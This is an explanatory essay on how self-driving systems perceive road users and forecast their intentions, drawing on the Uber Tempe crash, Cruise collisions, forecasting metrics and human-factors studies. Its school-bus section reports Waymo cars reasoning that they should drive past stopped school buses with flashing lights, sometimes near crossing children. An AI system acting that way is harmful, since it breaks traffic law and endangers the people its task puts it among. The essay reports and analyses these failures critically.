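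A sensor can cover a place and still return little information about it. Suppose a lidar sends out beams 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 0.4 degrees apart vertically. At 25 metres, more than 50 of them hit an adult, which is enough to give a rough outline. At 100 metres, only three or four do.

From these points, along with pixels and radar echoes, the detection network computes a raw score per category for each object. One common way to turn raw scores into confidence scores is the softmax function:

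$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_k$ is the raw score for category $k$ and $p_k$ is the confidence. If the raw scores are 2 for pedestrian, 1 for bicycle and 0.5 for vehicle, the confidences are 63%, 23% and 14%.

The first figure corresponds to a 63% chance that the object is a pedestrian only if the detector is calibrated, meaning that about 63% of the objects with this score are pedestrians. Engineers can check calibration on test scenes, but the result may not hold for a kind of scene that the test left out.

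Softmax also handles objects outside the trained categories poorly, because its outputs always add up to 100% across the trained categories. A mattress on the road might get raw scores of −3, −4 and −4.5, which indicate much weaker matches. The output would again be 63% pedestrian, 23% bicycle and 14% vehicle, because only the differences between the raw scores affect it.

Other detectors score each category separately, so the mattress can get a low score in all of them. If the software drops every object that scores below some threshold, the mattress disappears from the list sent to the planner. Adding a catch-all category such as "other" keeps it on the list, but the planner still needs a rule for how objects in that category behave.

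Engineers can avoid part of this problem by mapping occupied space. The software divides the surroundings into small cells and estimates how likely each one is to be filled, whether by a mattress or a pedestrian. If the odds start even, three readings that each favour "filled" by 7 to 3 raise them to 343 to 27, or about 93%, provided that their errors are independent. But this estimate doesn't show whether the object will start walking or whether the car could safely drive over it.

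### The Tempe crash

The Tempe crash shows how a system can detect a person early and still fail to brake. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test SUV was approaching at 44 mph with its ADS in control. The radar first detected her when she was about 107 metres away. From the system's logs, NTSB investigators worked out what happened next:

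| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between staying still and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the SUV's path |
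| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from the goal typical of its category. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. Whenever the system changed an object's category, it stopped using the earlier positions. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves almost 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, which is easy to measure from a series of positions. But after each change, the system had only one position, from which it couldn't calculate a speed.

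The software also gave pedestrians no explicit goal when they were away from a crosswalk. This was a strange omission, given that Uber's test operators told investigators they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. The software could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's measured movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

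The system detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to, so that it could check the hazard or the safety operator could take over. The operator had been looking down and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The SUV hit the woman at about 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

An attentive person would probably have done better. Four days later, a police officer drove the SUV towards a colleague in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle at the same spot. The officer could see the colleague from 194 metres away. That result overstates how far away a driver would normally see someone, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

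A simpler system might also have done better. The SUV came with Volvo's own emergency braking system, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the braking system avoided the crash in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber had changed these parts of its design by the time it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed and treated crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal. It also braked in an emergency without the one-second delay, even if braking could only reduce the force of the impact. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the system classified the woman as a pedestrian at 88 metres and started braking in time to avoid her. The simulation is good evidence that Uber fixed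 this fault, but it provides little evidence about faults that nobody had found yet.

Other developers have since made similar changes. Forecasting networks now commonly use an object's recent track along with its label, and engineers can train detection and forecasting together so that the forecast still reflects the object's movement when its label is uncertain. But a learned expectation can still override a correct measurement. In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi hit the back of an articulated bus after its model discarded lidar data that had correctly detected the bus, according to IEEE Spectrum.

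### Phantom braking

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake hard for a hazard that wasn't there. Sudden braking for no apparent reason is called phantom braking.

Even a very accurate detector can make a car brake for nothing. A system that checks for hazards ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car will brake unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. Engineers can require an alarm to persist over several checks, but a shadow that triggers one false alarm will often trigger another a tenth of a second later. At 70 mph, the car also travels about 3 metres during each extra check. Raising the confidence threshold reduces false alarms too, but the system will then miss more real hazards.

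Possible triggers of phantom braking include shadows and overhead structures. Metal signs and bridges return strong radar echoes, and a radar that measures height poorly can't easily distinguish a sign above the road from a lorry stopped on it. The cause of an individual case is often hard to establish. Missy Cummings, writing in IEEE Spectrum in 2023, called the cause a mystery and said the problem affected many manufacturers. She cites a May 2022 letter in which NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, told Tesla it had received 758 complaints about phantom braking in Model 3 and Model Y cars.

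NHTSA continues to receive complaints like these. Its *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), a letter to Daimler Trucks North America, cites 32 reports of false-positive emergency braking in certain Freightliner and Western Star vehicles from model years 2017 to 2022. The agency has opened an engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage of a US defect investigation. Complaint counts don't show how often false braking occurs, because many drivers never complain and some who do may have missed a real hazard.

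*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that both crashes involved Teslas stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. A stopped car on a fast road is particularly dangerous because drivers behind are slow to notice that they are closing on it. Tesla redacted from its crash reports why the cars had stopped, so the public can't tell whether either had braked for a phantom hazard.

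### Glare, fog and dust

Poor visibility more often causes the opposite error, in which the system misses something that is there. Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background according to

$$C(d) = C_0\, e^{-\beta d}$$

where $C_0$ is the contrast close up, $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ measures how thick the fog is. In fog with a visibility of 100 metres, $\beta$ is about 0.03 per metre, so an object 50 metres away keeps about 22% of its contrast. This loss affects eyes and cameras alike. A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so only about 5% of its light would survive the same 50 metres out and back, even before the usual weakening with distance. Radar waves are much longer than fog droplets are wide and pass through with little loss.

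When Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance in mid-2021, it developed software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and alert the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines nine crashes of cars using Full Self-Driving, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software didn't detect the conditions, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In each of the crashes that the agency learned of only through Tesla's answers, the system also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

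Tesla has since updated the software that detects poor visibility. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also says it has eliminated the glare problem by directly counting the light that reaches the camera sensor. NHTSA didn't know which cars had the visibility update when it wrote its summary. The agency also believes limitations in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting, so nine is probably a minimum.

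In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). This could eventually give the agency grounds to seek a recall, according to Transport Topics. In July, the agency's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked how far away Tesla's system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

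NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of the questions, including the one about the radar document. The figures on detection distance were due on 12 August. NHTSA has not announced a recall or closed the case.

People drive badly in fog and glare too, but a driver dazzled by low sun usually knows it and can slow down or lower the visor. In its July letter, NHTSA raises the possibility that the drivers in the nine crashes didn't know that the system's view had deteriorated or that they needed to step in. A clear view through the windscreen may not help drivers judge how well the system can see, because a camera elsewhere on the car can be facing straight into the sun.

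At night, people are worse at judging how well they can see. They can steer almost as well in dim light as in daylight, but they are far less able to recognise a pedestrian in dark clothes. Because steering still feels easy, many drive too fast to stop within the range of their headlights. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness barely affects it.

### Human and machine vision in the laboratory

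In experiments published in 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and neural networks the same images, each combining the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a standard network, did so only 22% of the time, although it classified ordinary photographs well. A cat in an ordinary photograph has both the shape and the fur of a cat, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one a network uses.

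Later networks look more human on this test. In 2023 researchers at Google reported that a much larger model, ViT-22B, went by shape 87% of the time. The low figure for ResNet-50 therefore reflects one generation of networks and their training, and it doesn't show that machines in general rely on texture more than people do.

Geirhos and colleagues had already found in 2021 that the gap between people and models had partly narrowed. They compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including blurred pictures, noisy pictures and sketches. The best models matched or beat the people on most of the sets. Error consistency was still clearly lower between models and people than among people, so a model can match human accuracy while often making errors on different pictures. Training models on far more images raised their error consistency with people.

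The people in these tests saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. That allows a fair comparison with a network that processes an image once, but a driver can look again. The tests also used single photographs, while a robotaxi has several cameras that record objects as they move. The tests therefore don't measure how well any robotaxi recognises a pedestrian.

Small changes to an image that a person would hardly notice can also mislead a network. Such changes can also influence people's judgements slightly. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues altered pictures very slightly to push networks towards a wrong category, such as "cat", and then asked people which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat. Neither picture showed a cat, but people chose the one altered towards "cat" somewhat more often than they would have by chance, even when the changes were barely visible. Researchers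 had long treated the effect of such changes on networks as a clear difference between people and machines.

This suggests that people and networks use some of the same visual cues, but the effect is much larger in networks. The people were choosing between two pictures that they could see were not cats, and the changes shifted their choices only a little. A network given the same kind of picture may label it a cat with high confidence.

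### Where each driver sees more

An ADS with several kinds of sensor covers more of the street than a person can and measures it more accurately. In the same tenth of a second, it can track the child, an oncoming van and a cyclist coming up behind, and it doesn't get distracted or tired. Its advantage is probably greatest at night and at the edges of the scene, where human drivers miss people they could have seen. A camera-only system has the same wide coverage but less of an advantage in measuring distance and in fog.

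People do better than machines when the difficulty is recognising what something is. Anyone who had noticed the woman in Tempe would quickly have seen that she was a person walking with a bicycle, and would not have forgotten her earlier movement while working out what she was. People can also be careful around something they can't identify. Larger models and mapping occupied space will probably narrow this gap, but the 2021 experiments give a reason to test for it separately rather than assume it closes as accuracy improves.

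Because of these differences, it can be sensible for a human driver and an ADS to behave differently at the same place. A human driver stops at a stop sign partly to get time to look both ways. An ADS can scan the whole junction in a fraction of a second, so it might be able to cross safely without stopping. But as Scientific American points out, a car that rolled through would alarm people nearby, who expect it to follow the same rules as a human driver.

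## How each driver infers what others intend

A driver who notices a child between parked cars has to judge what the child will do next. One approach is to predict her path, meaning where she will be in one, two and three seconds. Another is intent inference, which means working out what she is trying to do. She will probably stay where she is if she is waiting for a friend, but if she wants a ball that has rolled across the road, she will probably go after it.

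The two approaches usually give the same answer, but they can differ when something changes. Suppose a van pulls up and blocks the gap in front of her. A driver who knows about the ball will expect her to come round one end of the van, even though nobody has seen her move that way. A prediction based only on her earlier movement would be that she stays standing behind the van.

One-year-olds already use others' goals to predict what they will do. In a 1995 experiment, György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants an animation of a small circle jumping over a barrier to reach a larger one. They then removed the barrier. The infants looked longer, a standard sign of surprise, when the small circle repeated its jump than when it went straight across. They had seen the jump before, but the straight path was now a more sensible way to reach the larger circle.

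Bayes' rule gives the logic of working back from a movement to a goal:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{movement}) = \frac{P(\text{movement} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{movement} \mid g)\,P(g)}$$

Suppose 10% of the people walking along a pavement are about to cross the road. Of these, 80% first look over their shoulder at the traffic, but only 5% of the others do. If a pedestrian looks over her shoulder, then by Bayes' rule the chance that she is about to cross rises from 10% to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.045), or 64%. Few people do this arithmetic while driving, but in 2009 Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum found that a model based on Bayes' rule closely matched people's guesses about where a moving figure was heading.

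A neural network could also learn to predict the crossing directly from the glance, without representing any wish to cross. Its forecast would be just as good on that pavement. The difference would show only in a case like the van, where the usual link between the cue and the path no longer holds.

### How people read one another

Drivers and pedestrians often say they rely on eye contact. IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* reports that pedestrians usually take a lack of interaction as a sign that the driver hasn't seen them, but that people in parts of New York City avoid eye contact on purpose to force the other party to yield. The meaning of a look therefore depends on the place. A pedestrian who looks away from an approaching car may be unaware of it, or aware of it and determined to go first.

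Eye contact probably matters less than people believe. AlAdawy and colleagues (2019) tested how far away pedestrians could see a driver through the windscreen. In typical light, more than 90% couldn't tell from 15 metres where the driver was looking, and couldn't see the driver at all from 30. A car doing 25 mph covers 30 metres in less than three seconds, and most pedestrians have decided whether to cross by the time it is that close. Deliberate signals are uncommon too. Lee and colleagues (2021) observed 701 encounters between road users in Athens, Leeds and Munich, and seldom saw anyone wave, flash their lights or use the horn.

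Most of the information therefore has to come from movement. A driver braking gently from 25 mph to stop in 30 metres slows by only about 1 metre per second, or 9%, in the first half-second, which is very hard to see from in front. In video experiments by Ackermann and colleagues (2019), people recognised strong braking sooner than gentle braking. Some drivers use this effect, slowing early and more sharply than they need to so that a pedestrian can tell they are giving way.

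Posture helps drivers predict what pedestrians will do. Schmidt and Färber (2009) showed people videos of pedestrians at the kerb and masked different parts of the picture. Viewers who could see only the pedestrian's track across the scene predicted crossings less well than those who could also see the head and legs. Experience also helps. Jackson, Chapman and Crundall (2009) stopped driving videos just before a hazard developed and asked drivers what would happen next. Experienced drivers gave more correct answers than new ones, though neither group was close to perfect.

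These results are mildly encouraging for machines. An ADS would have little chance of interacting with people if they depended on eye contact, but it measures speed and position better than a person does. Whether it correctly infers what others intend from those measurements depends on the forecaster.

### From past positions to possible paths

A motion forecaster takes in the recent track of every road user the ADS has detected, usually as positions, speeds and headings sampled several times a second. It also receives each road user's category, the lane layout and the state of any traffic lights. In the forecasting dataset that Waymo publishes for researchers, the forecaster gets about one second of history and must predict the next eight seconds.

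A single predicted path would work badly. If half the cars at a junction turn left and half turn right, the path with the smallest average error goes straight on, where there may be no road. Forecasting models therefore output several candidate paths, commonly six, each with a probability. During training, engineers often correct only the candidate that came closest to what happened and raise its probability, which leaves the others to cover other possibilities.

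The forecaster can treat road users separately or together. For example, two cars may reach a narrow bridge from opposite ends at the same moment, with room for only one to cross. Each is equally likely to go first. A forecaster that treats them separately gives each car a 50% chance of going, and a planner that multiplies these numbers gets the probabilities in the middle column below. A joint forecast instead assigns a probability to each combination of the two cars' actions.

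| Outcome | Two separate forecasts, multiplied | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first car goes | 25% | 49% |
| Only the second car goes | 25% | 49% |
| Both go | 25% | 1% |
| Both wait | 25% | 1% |

The separate forecasts are correct for each car, but together they imply a one-in-four chance of a head-on meeting that the drivers would almost certainly avoid. Joint forecasts take more computation because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of road users. Ten road users with six candidate paths each have about 60 million possible combinations.

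When one of the two cars is the ADS, the planner must also predict how the other driver will respond to its move. Trautman and Krause described the "freezing robot problem" in 2010. When a robot in a crowd can't predict how people will respond to it, its forecasts of their movements spread until they cover every path, and the robot stops. People get through the same crowd because each expects the others to make a little room.

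### A near-perfect score for a forecast that fails

Researchers usually score a forecaster by its best guess. The minimum final displacement error is

$$\text{minFDE} = \min_{k} \lVert \hat{y}_k(T) - y(T) \rVert$$

where $\hat{y}_k(T)$ is the position at the end of candidate path $k$ and $y(T)$ is where the road user really was at that time. A related score averages the error over the whole path. Both use only the closest candidate, and neither uses its probability.

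On the residential street, a forecaster might produce these six paths for the child, who then walks out in front of the car:

| Candidate path | Probability | Error after 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Stays between the cars | 60% | 4.2 m |
| Walks along the gutter towards the car | 18% | 5.5 m |
| Walks along the gutter away from the car | 10% | 5.5 m |
| Goes back to the pavement | 7% | 6.0 m |
| Takes one step and stops | 3% | 3.4 m |
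| Crosses the road | 2% | 0.2 m |

The score is 0.2 metres, which is almost perfect. But suppose the planner ignores any path with a probability below 5%, to save computing time and avoid braking for every remote possibility. The child isn't in the lane in any of the four remaining paths, so the car doesn't slow down.

A better score, used with Argoverse 2, another public dataset, adds $(1-p)^2$ to the error, where $p$ is the probability given to the closest path. This raises the child's score from 0.2 to 1.16. If the forecaster had given the crossing a 60% probability, the score would have been only 0.36. Waymo's dataset also has a measure that uses the probabilities. But these scores are averages over many thousands of ordinary scenes, so a forecaster can score very well while ranking a rare crossing last.

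It might seem that the planner should simply keep the unlikely paths. If hitting someone costs 1,000 times as much as braking unnecessarily, and braking always prevents the collision, then the car should brake whenever

$$p \times 1000 > 1, \quad \text{that is, whenever } p > 0.1\%$$

The child's 2% is twenty times this threshold. The trouble is that a blunt forecaster will put many other people above it as well.

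If one in 500 people standing near a kerb steps out, a forecaster that can't tell them apart gives each a 0.2% probability of stepping out. This is perfectly calibrated, but it makes the car brake for all 500. A forecaster that could use posture and gaze might give 490 of them 0.01% and the other ten about 9.5%. It would be equally well calibrated, but the car would brake only for those ten.

Real planners have gentler options than a full stop, such as slowing down or moving over, and a cost ratio of 1,000 is only an illustration. But if the planner relies on coarse predictions, engineers still have to accept either an overly cautious car or one that ignores some real hazards. A driver who can see that the man at the bus stop is reading his phone and facing away from the road has less need to make that trade-off.

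### Which road users change the forecast

A forecaster's scores don't show what its predictions depend on. In *CausalAgents*, Roelofs and colleagues at Waymo (2022) tested this by removing road users from recorded scenes. People first marked everyone who had influenced the driver of the recording car in any way. The researchers then deleted the road users that nobody had marked, such as cars parked well away from the route, and ran the forecasters again. The average path error of the models they tested changed by 25% to 38%, so the forecasts depended partly on road users that people had judged irrelevant to the driver.

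A change in the error doesn't always mean the forecast got worse, and some of the "irrelevant" cars may have been informative, since a row of parked cars suggests a residential street, where people drive slowly. The labels also record people's beliefs about what influenced a driver, and those beliefs could be wrong. Still, a person who expects a car to stop at a red light would probably expect the same if a parked car three streets away disappeared. Roelofs and colleagues found that training on more data, and on scenes with irrelevant road users deleted at random, made the models more stable.

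Other researchers have tried to predict intentions directly. Rasouli and colleagues (2019) filmed pedestrians from a car in Toronto and asked several hundred people whether each pedestrian wanted to cross. This separates intent from path, because someone can want to cross and still wait for a gap. Their network matched the viewers' judgements 79% of the time, and adding its estimate of intent improved the forecast of where the pedestrian would go. Gesnouin and colleagues (2022) tested several crossing-prediction networks, each on a dataset from a different source than its training data. The networks did much worse than on data from the original source, which suggests that they had partly learned patterns specific to that source.

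In *Toward Safety-First Human-Like Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Time-Varying Traffic Flow*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built intent inference into a planner. Their network weights each region of the camera image and each moment of the recent past by how useful it is. It then estimates what the surrounding drivers intend and passes this estimate to the part that chooses the car's action. The planner is also penalized for entering space where another road user has the right of way. In a driving simulator, the method raised the smallest time gap to other vehicles by 41.8% and average speed by 2.5%. These results show good driving, but they are weak evidence that the inferred intentions were correct, because a car can keep larger gaps without inferring anybody's intentions.

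Interactive planning goes further and treats other drivers as people who are also making plans. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Hypergame-based Cognition Modeling and Intention Interpretation for Human-Driven Vehicles*, model each driver as minimising

$$J = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\Big(\lVert x(k+1) - x_{\text{ref}}(k+1)\rVert_Q^2 + \lVert u(k)\rVert_R^2\Big)$$

Here $x$ is the car's state, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the driver's desired path and $u$ is the driver's use of the pedals and wheel. The weights $Q$ and $R$ describe driving style. A driver with a large $Q$ stays close to the desired path, while one with a large $R$ avoids sharp steering and braking. The automated cars estimate these weights from the human driver's movements.

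Earlier methods of this kind typically assumed that the human driver knew every automated car's goal. Chen and colleagues drop that assumption. Their model uses a branch of game theory for players with mistaken beliefs about the game. The human driver responds to what he thinks the automated cars' goals are, and the automated cars have to allow for his mistakes.

However, the method assumes that the automated cars already know where the human driver is trying to end up. The paper's "intention interpretation" therefore covers how someone drives towards a known target, but not how to identify that target, which a driver on a real motorway would have to do first. The tests were simulated lane changes with one human driver among several automated cars that share their plans by radio, a much easier setting than a street full of pedestrians.

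### The hidden front of a bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car collided with an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) traces the collision to a forecast. The bus had pulled out from a stop ahead of the car, and the automated driving system (ADS) at first detected both the front and rear sections of the bus. As the bus straightened in the lane, its rear section hid the front one. The bus then slowed down.

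The ADS sensibly kept the front section of the bus in its model of the scene while that section was hidden. But it treated the front as still moving forward with the traffic. Because the two sections are joined, it predicted that the rear would follow, even though the rear was slowing in front of the car, and the car braked too late.

The car has little time to correct such an error, as an illustrative example shows. Suppose the car is 10 metres behind the bus, both are travelling at 9 metres per second (20 mph), and the bus brakes at 3 metres per second squared. If the car takes one second to correct its forecast that the bus will keep moving, it can still stop easily. If it takes two seconds, the gap will have shrunk to 4 metres, and the bus will roll another 1.5 metres before it stops, which leaves the car 5.5 metres. Even braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 5.8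 metres, so it would hit the bus.

A person following the bus would probably have inferred from the slowing rear section that the attached front section was slowing too. The ADS also relied on the link between the sections, but it reasoned in the opposite direction, giving more weight to an assumption about the front section, which it couldn't detect, than to its measurement of the rear section, which it could. The error concerned the bus's path, and avoiding it did not require understanding the bus driver's purpose. According to Cruise, the error could occur only if both sections were in view, the front was then hidden, and the bus braked close to the car, all within a few seconds. Cruise had introduced the faulty software in January, found no other collision with this cause and updated all 300 affected vehicles two days after the crash.

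Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) explains that before the June 2022 collision, the ADS predicted that the Prius would turn right into the Cruise car's path. It made this prediction because the Prius was in a lane reserved for buses and right turns. But the Prius was doing about 40 mph in a 25 mph lane, which suggested that its driver did not intend to turn. Taking a tight city corner with a radius of 10 metres at that speed would require a sideways acceleration of more than 3 g, about three times what ordinary tyres can provide, so the driver would have had to brake very hard first.

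Cruise maintained that its car had reasonably predicted that the other driver would follow the lane markings and turn. The police put most of the blame on that driver, who was speeding and went straight on from a turning lane. The incident was the only one of its kind in more than 123,560 driverless left turns across traffic. Many human drivers would also have trusted the lane markings, at least at first.

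### The school bus

US law generally requires traffic to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on before the lights were off. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA.

Waymo designed its ADS to avoid holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. This is useful when a robotaxi is blocking a bus that is trying to pull out. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this problem. On 20 August 2025, Waymo issued a release that changed how the system predicts what other road users intend. With the new method, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes determined that it might be blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on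 to clear the way.

Waymo wrote that the ADS "reasoned that it should proceed". The steps look like reasoning, and each would be sensible in another situation: a bus is nearby, the car may be in its way, cars shouldn't block buses, and so the car should move. A person would reject the second step because children are getting on, so the bus is going to stay where it is, and the flashing lights that made the car stop signal that. The ADS therefore attributed the wrong intention, or something like an intention, to the bus.

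The case also shows that the effects of a change in forecasting are hard to foresee. According to Waymo, the faulty behaviour appeared because the new predictions activated an older feature in a situation where it had previously done no harm. An engineer who checked only whether the new forecasts were more accurate on average could easily have missed the fault.

The first known case was on 22 September 2025, when a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then went past. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to its report to NHTSA, the automated driving system no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing. This change of priority doesn't establish that the system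 has stopped misjudging what the bus is about to do, although the update included other improvements around school buses.

NHTSA opened its first investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it and along its whole left side, passing near children who were getting off. The school district in Austin recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools six, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, the car moved off while a student was crossing the road.

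On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a recall has worked. The query, numbered RQ26006 in The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete.

That is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the fix had no effect. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software in mid-September and the end of the update. About 50 weeks had passed since then, although schools were closed for some of them. If there were ten incidents in the first period and 15 in the second, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than 70%. Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026, but there could have been violations that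 no one caught.

The later incidents may also have different causes. For example, the Austin incident of January 2026 followed a remote agent's wrong answer, so a new rule about blocking buses would not have prevented it. The query is meant to "identify the causes" of the reports received since the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

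### People reading driverless cars

Other road users also have to work out what a driverless car is about to do. Since the mid-2010s, Barry Brown, a professor of human–computer interaction at Stockholm University, has studied how they do this. Developers publish little about such encounters, so he and his colleagues rely heavily on videos that passengers and enthusiasts post on YouTube.

Brown and Laurier's *The Trouble with Autopilots* (2017) examined how drivers communicate through the movement of their cars. VICE describes Brown's early collection as 93 videos, mostly of Tesla's driver assistance system, with nine of Google's self-driving cars. Most of the driving was fine, but in one video, two cars using automation had stopped at a red light with a large gap between them. A human driver took the gap as a polite invitation and moved into it, but the system was only keeping its usual distance.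 In another video, a Google car at a four-way stop crept forward to show that it was about to go, but it moved so little that the other driver didn't notice.

The later study *The Halting Problem* drew on 18 hours of footage from 70 videos, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Self-driving cars lack social intelligence in traffic* (2023). In one video, a family of four stands at the kerb of a residential street, away from any crossing. A driverless car slows as it approaches, and the two adults wave it on. The car stops beside them for 11 seconds. The family takes this as permission and starts to cross, but the car begins to move. They jump back onto the pavement while the person in the back seat apologises through the window.

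Each side misread the other. The car gave no sign of responding to the wave, which a human driver would have understood. The parents took the car's 11-second stop as an offer to let them cross, because a human driver who stops that long beside a waiting family nearly always means it as one. The software may have stopped the car only because people were near its path, and started it again when its estimate of the risk fell.

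In an article in The Conversation, Brown explains that people read five things in a car's movement: gaps, speed, position, indicating and stopping. Drivers combine them to make and accept offers or to show that they are in a hurry. If a system chooses its gap for braking distance alone, other drivers still read the gap as a signal because they can't tell why it was chosen. Brown also reports that self-driving cars most often responded to an unusual situation, even a slightly misplaced traffic cone, by halting in the road.

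The problem persisted in 2026. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), Brown describes driverless cars at American four-way stops, where the first to arrive should go first. The cars take a long time to decide, and sometimes set off at the same moment as another driver and stop again. By then, the other driver can no longer tell whether the car is going. Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University, who spent long periods riding on driverless shuttle buses to film them, points out that human interaction has no "time-out mode". When a vehicle stops to wait for better information, people around it will try to interpret the stop.

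This partly results from the blunt forecasts described above. If the forecaster gives each driver at the junction a 50% chance of going, the cautious choice is to wait. A human driver resolves the same uncertainty by rolling forward slightly and watching how the others react. According to VICE, Brown worries that other drivers will learn to cut in front of cars that always slow down. If they do, recordings of how they drove before would become a poorer guide to their behaviour.

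The videos are better evidence that these misunderstandings happen than of how often they happen, because people tend to post strange moments rather than uneventful rides. The 2017 collection also mainly showed driver-assistance systems that are now very old, so a failure at a four-way stop in one of those videos is weak evidence about current robotaxis. Brown's more recent field recordings in the United States are harder to dismiss, but the university's account of them includes no counts.

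### People misread one another too

People also misjudge each other, as the Finnish cyclists did when they expected the car to give way. Human drivers can also do worse than the machine at the task it failed. In the Austin incident of January 2026, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. Five other vehicles drove past while the bus was loading, three of them before the Waymo car had requested help, according to the NTSB. Those drivers may have understood the bus and ignored it, which is no safer for the children than misunderstanding it.

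People can also deal with a car that seems to have nobody in it. In a 2016 experiment, Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume that looked like an empty car seat. Pedestrians on a university campus mostly crossed in front of the car without much trouble. Because a person was driving, though, the car slowed and stopped as people expect. The experiment suggests that people can do without a visible driver if the car's movement is familiar, which fits the finding that few pedestrians can see the driver's eyes anyway. It doesn't show how they cope when the movement is unfamiliar too.

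Misunderstandings between human drivers don't settle whether human and machine drivers infer intentions alike. Two people who misread each other at a junction usually share conventions and have misjudged which one applies. They can sort it out with a wave or a nod. In the family's case, waving did nothing, and a human passenger cleared up the misunderstanding.

A forecasting model may represent goals even if it wasn't explicitly designed to, because estimating where a person is heading helps it predict their next eight seconds of movement. Some designs include this step explicitly. For example, a 2020 method called TNT predicts a set of likely end points, then draws a path to each and ranks the paths. The end points are only a few seconds ahead, but for a pedestrian at the kerb, the far pavement is close to being a goal.

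There is also some evidence from inside trained forecasting networks. In *Words in Motion* (2024), Tas and Wagner found that the networks' internal states reliably encoded recognisable features such as speed and direction. When they altered a state to change one of these features, the predicted path changed accordingly, so the networks can encode meaningful, usable information that nobody labelled for them. But speed and direction are properties of a path, and a goal such as fetching a ball is much harder to look for.

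Researchers could test whether a forecaster represents goals by editing recorded scenes. In the scene with the child, the ball and the gap between the parked cars, they could add a van across the gap. If the forecaster represents something like the child's goal, its candidate paths should shift to the two ends of the van, and shift back if the researchers delete the ball. A forecaster that has learned only how children near parked cars usually move should not respond to the ball.

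## How the failures differ

Editing a recorded scene is a controlled way to find out what a driving system responds to, but on public roads people mostly find out when something goes wrong. A failure mode is a recurring type of failure, described by its trigger and the driver's response. In a common human failure mode, the driver reads a text message (the trigger) and drifts out of the lane (the response).

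The trigger matters because very different ones can lead to the same response. A person and an ADS may both drive into a closed lane, the person because he is drunk and the ADS because it hasn't recognised the cones. Breath tests can catch the drunk driver, but they won't help the ADS recognise cones. It also matters whether the driver notices the error, whether other drivers are likely to make it too, and how someone can correct it.

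### What people get wrong

The regulator NHTSA counted 40,901 deaths on American roads in 2023. Its early estimate for 2024 was slightly lower, at 39,345. The 2023 figures for the best-known human triggers are:
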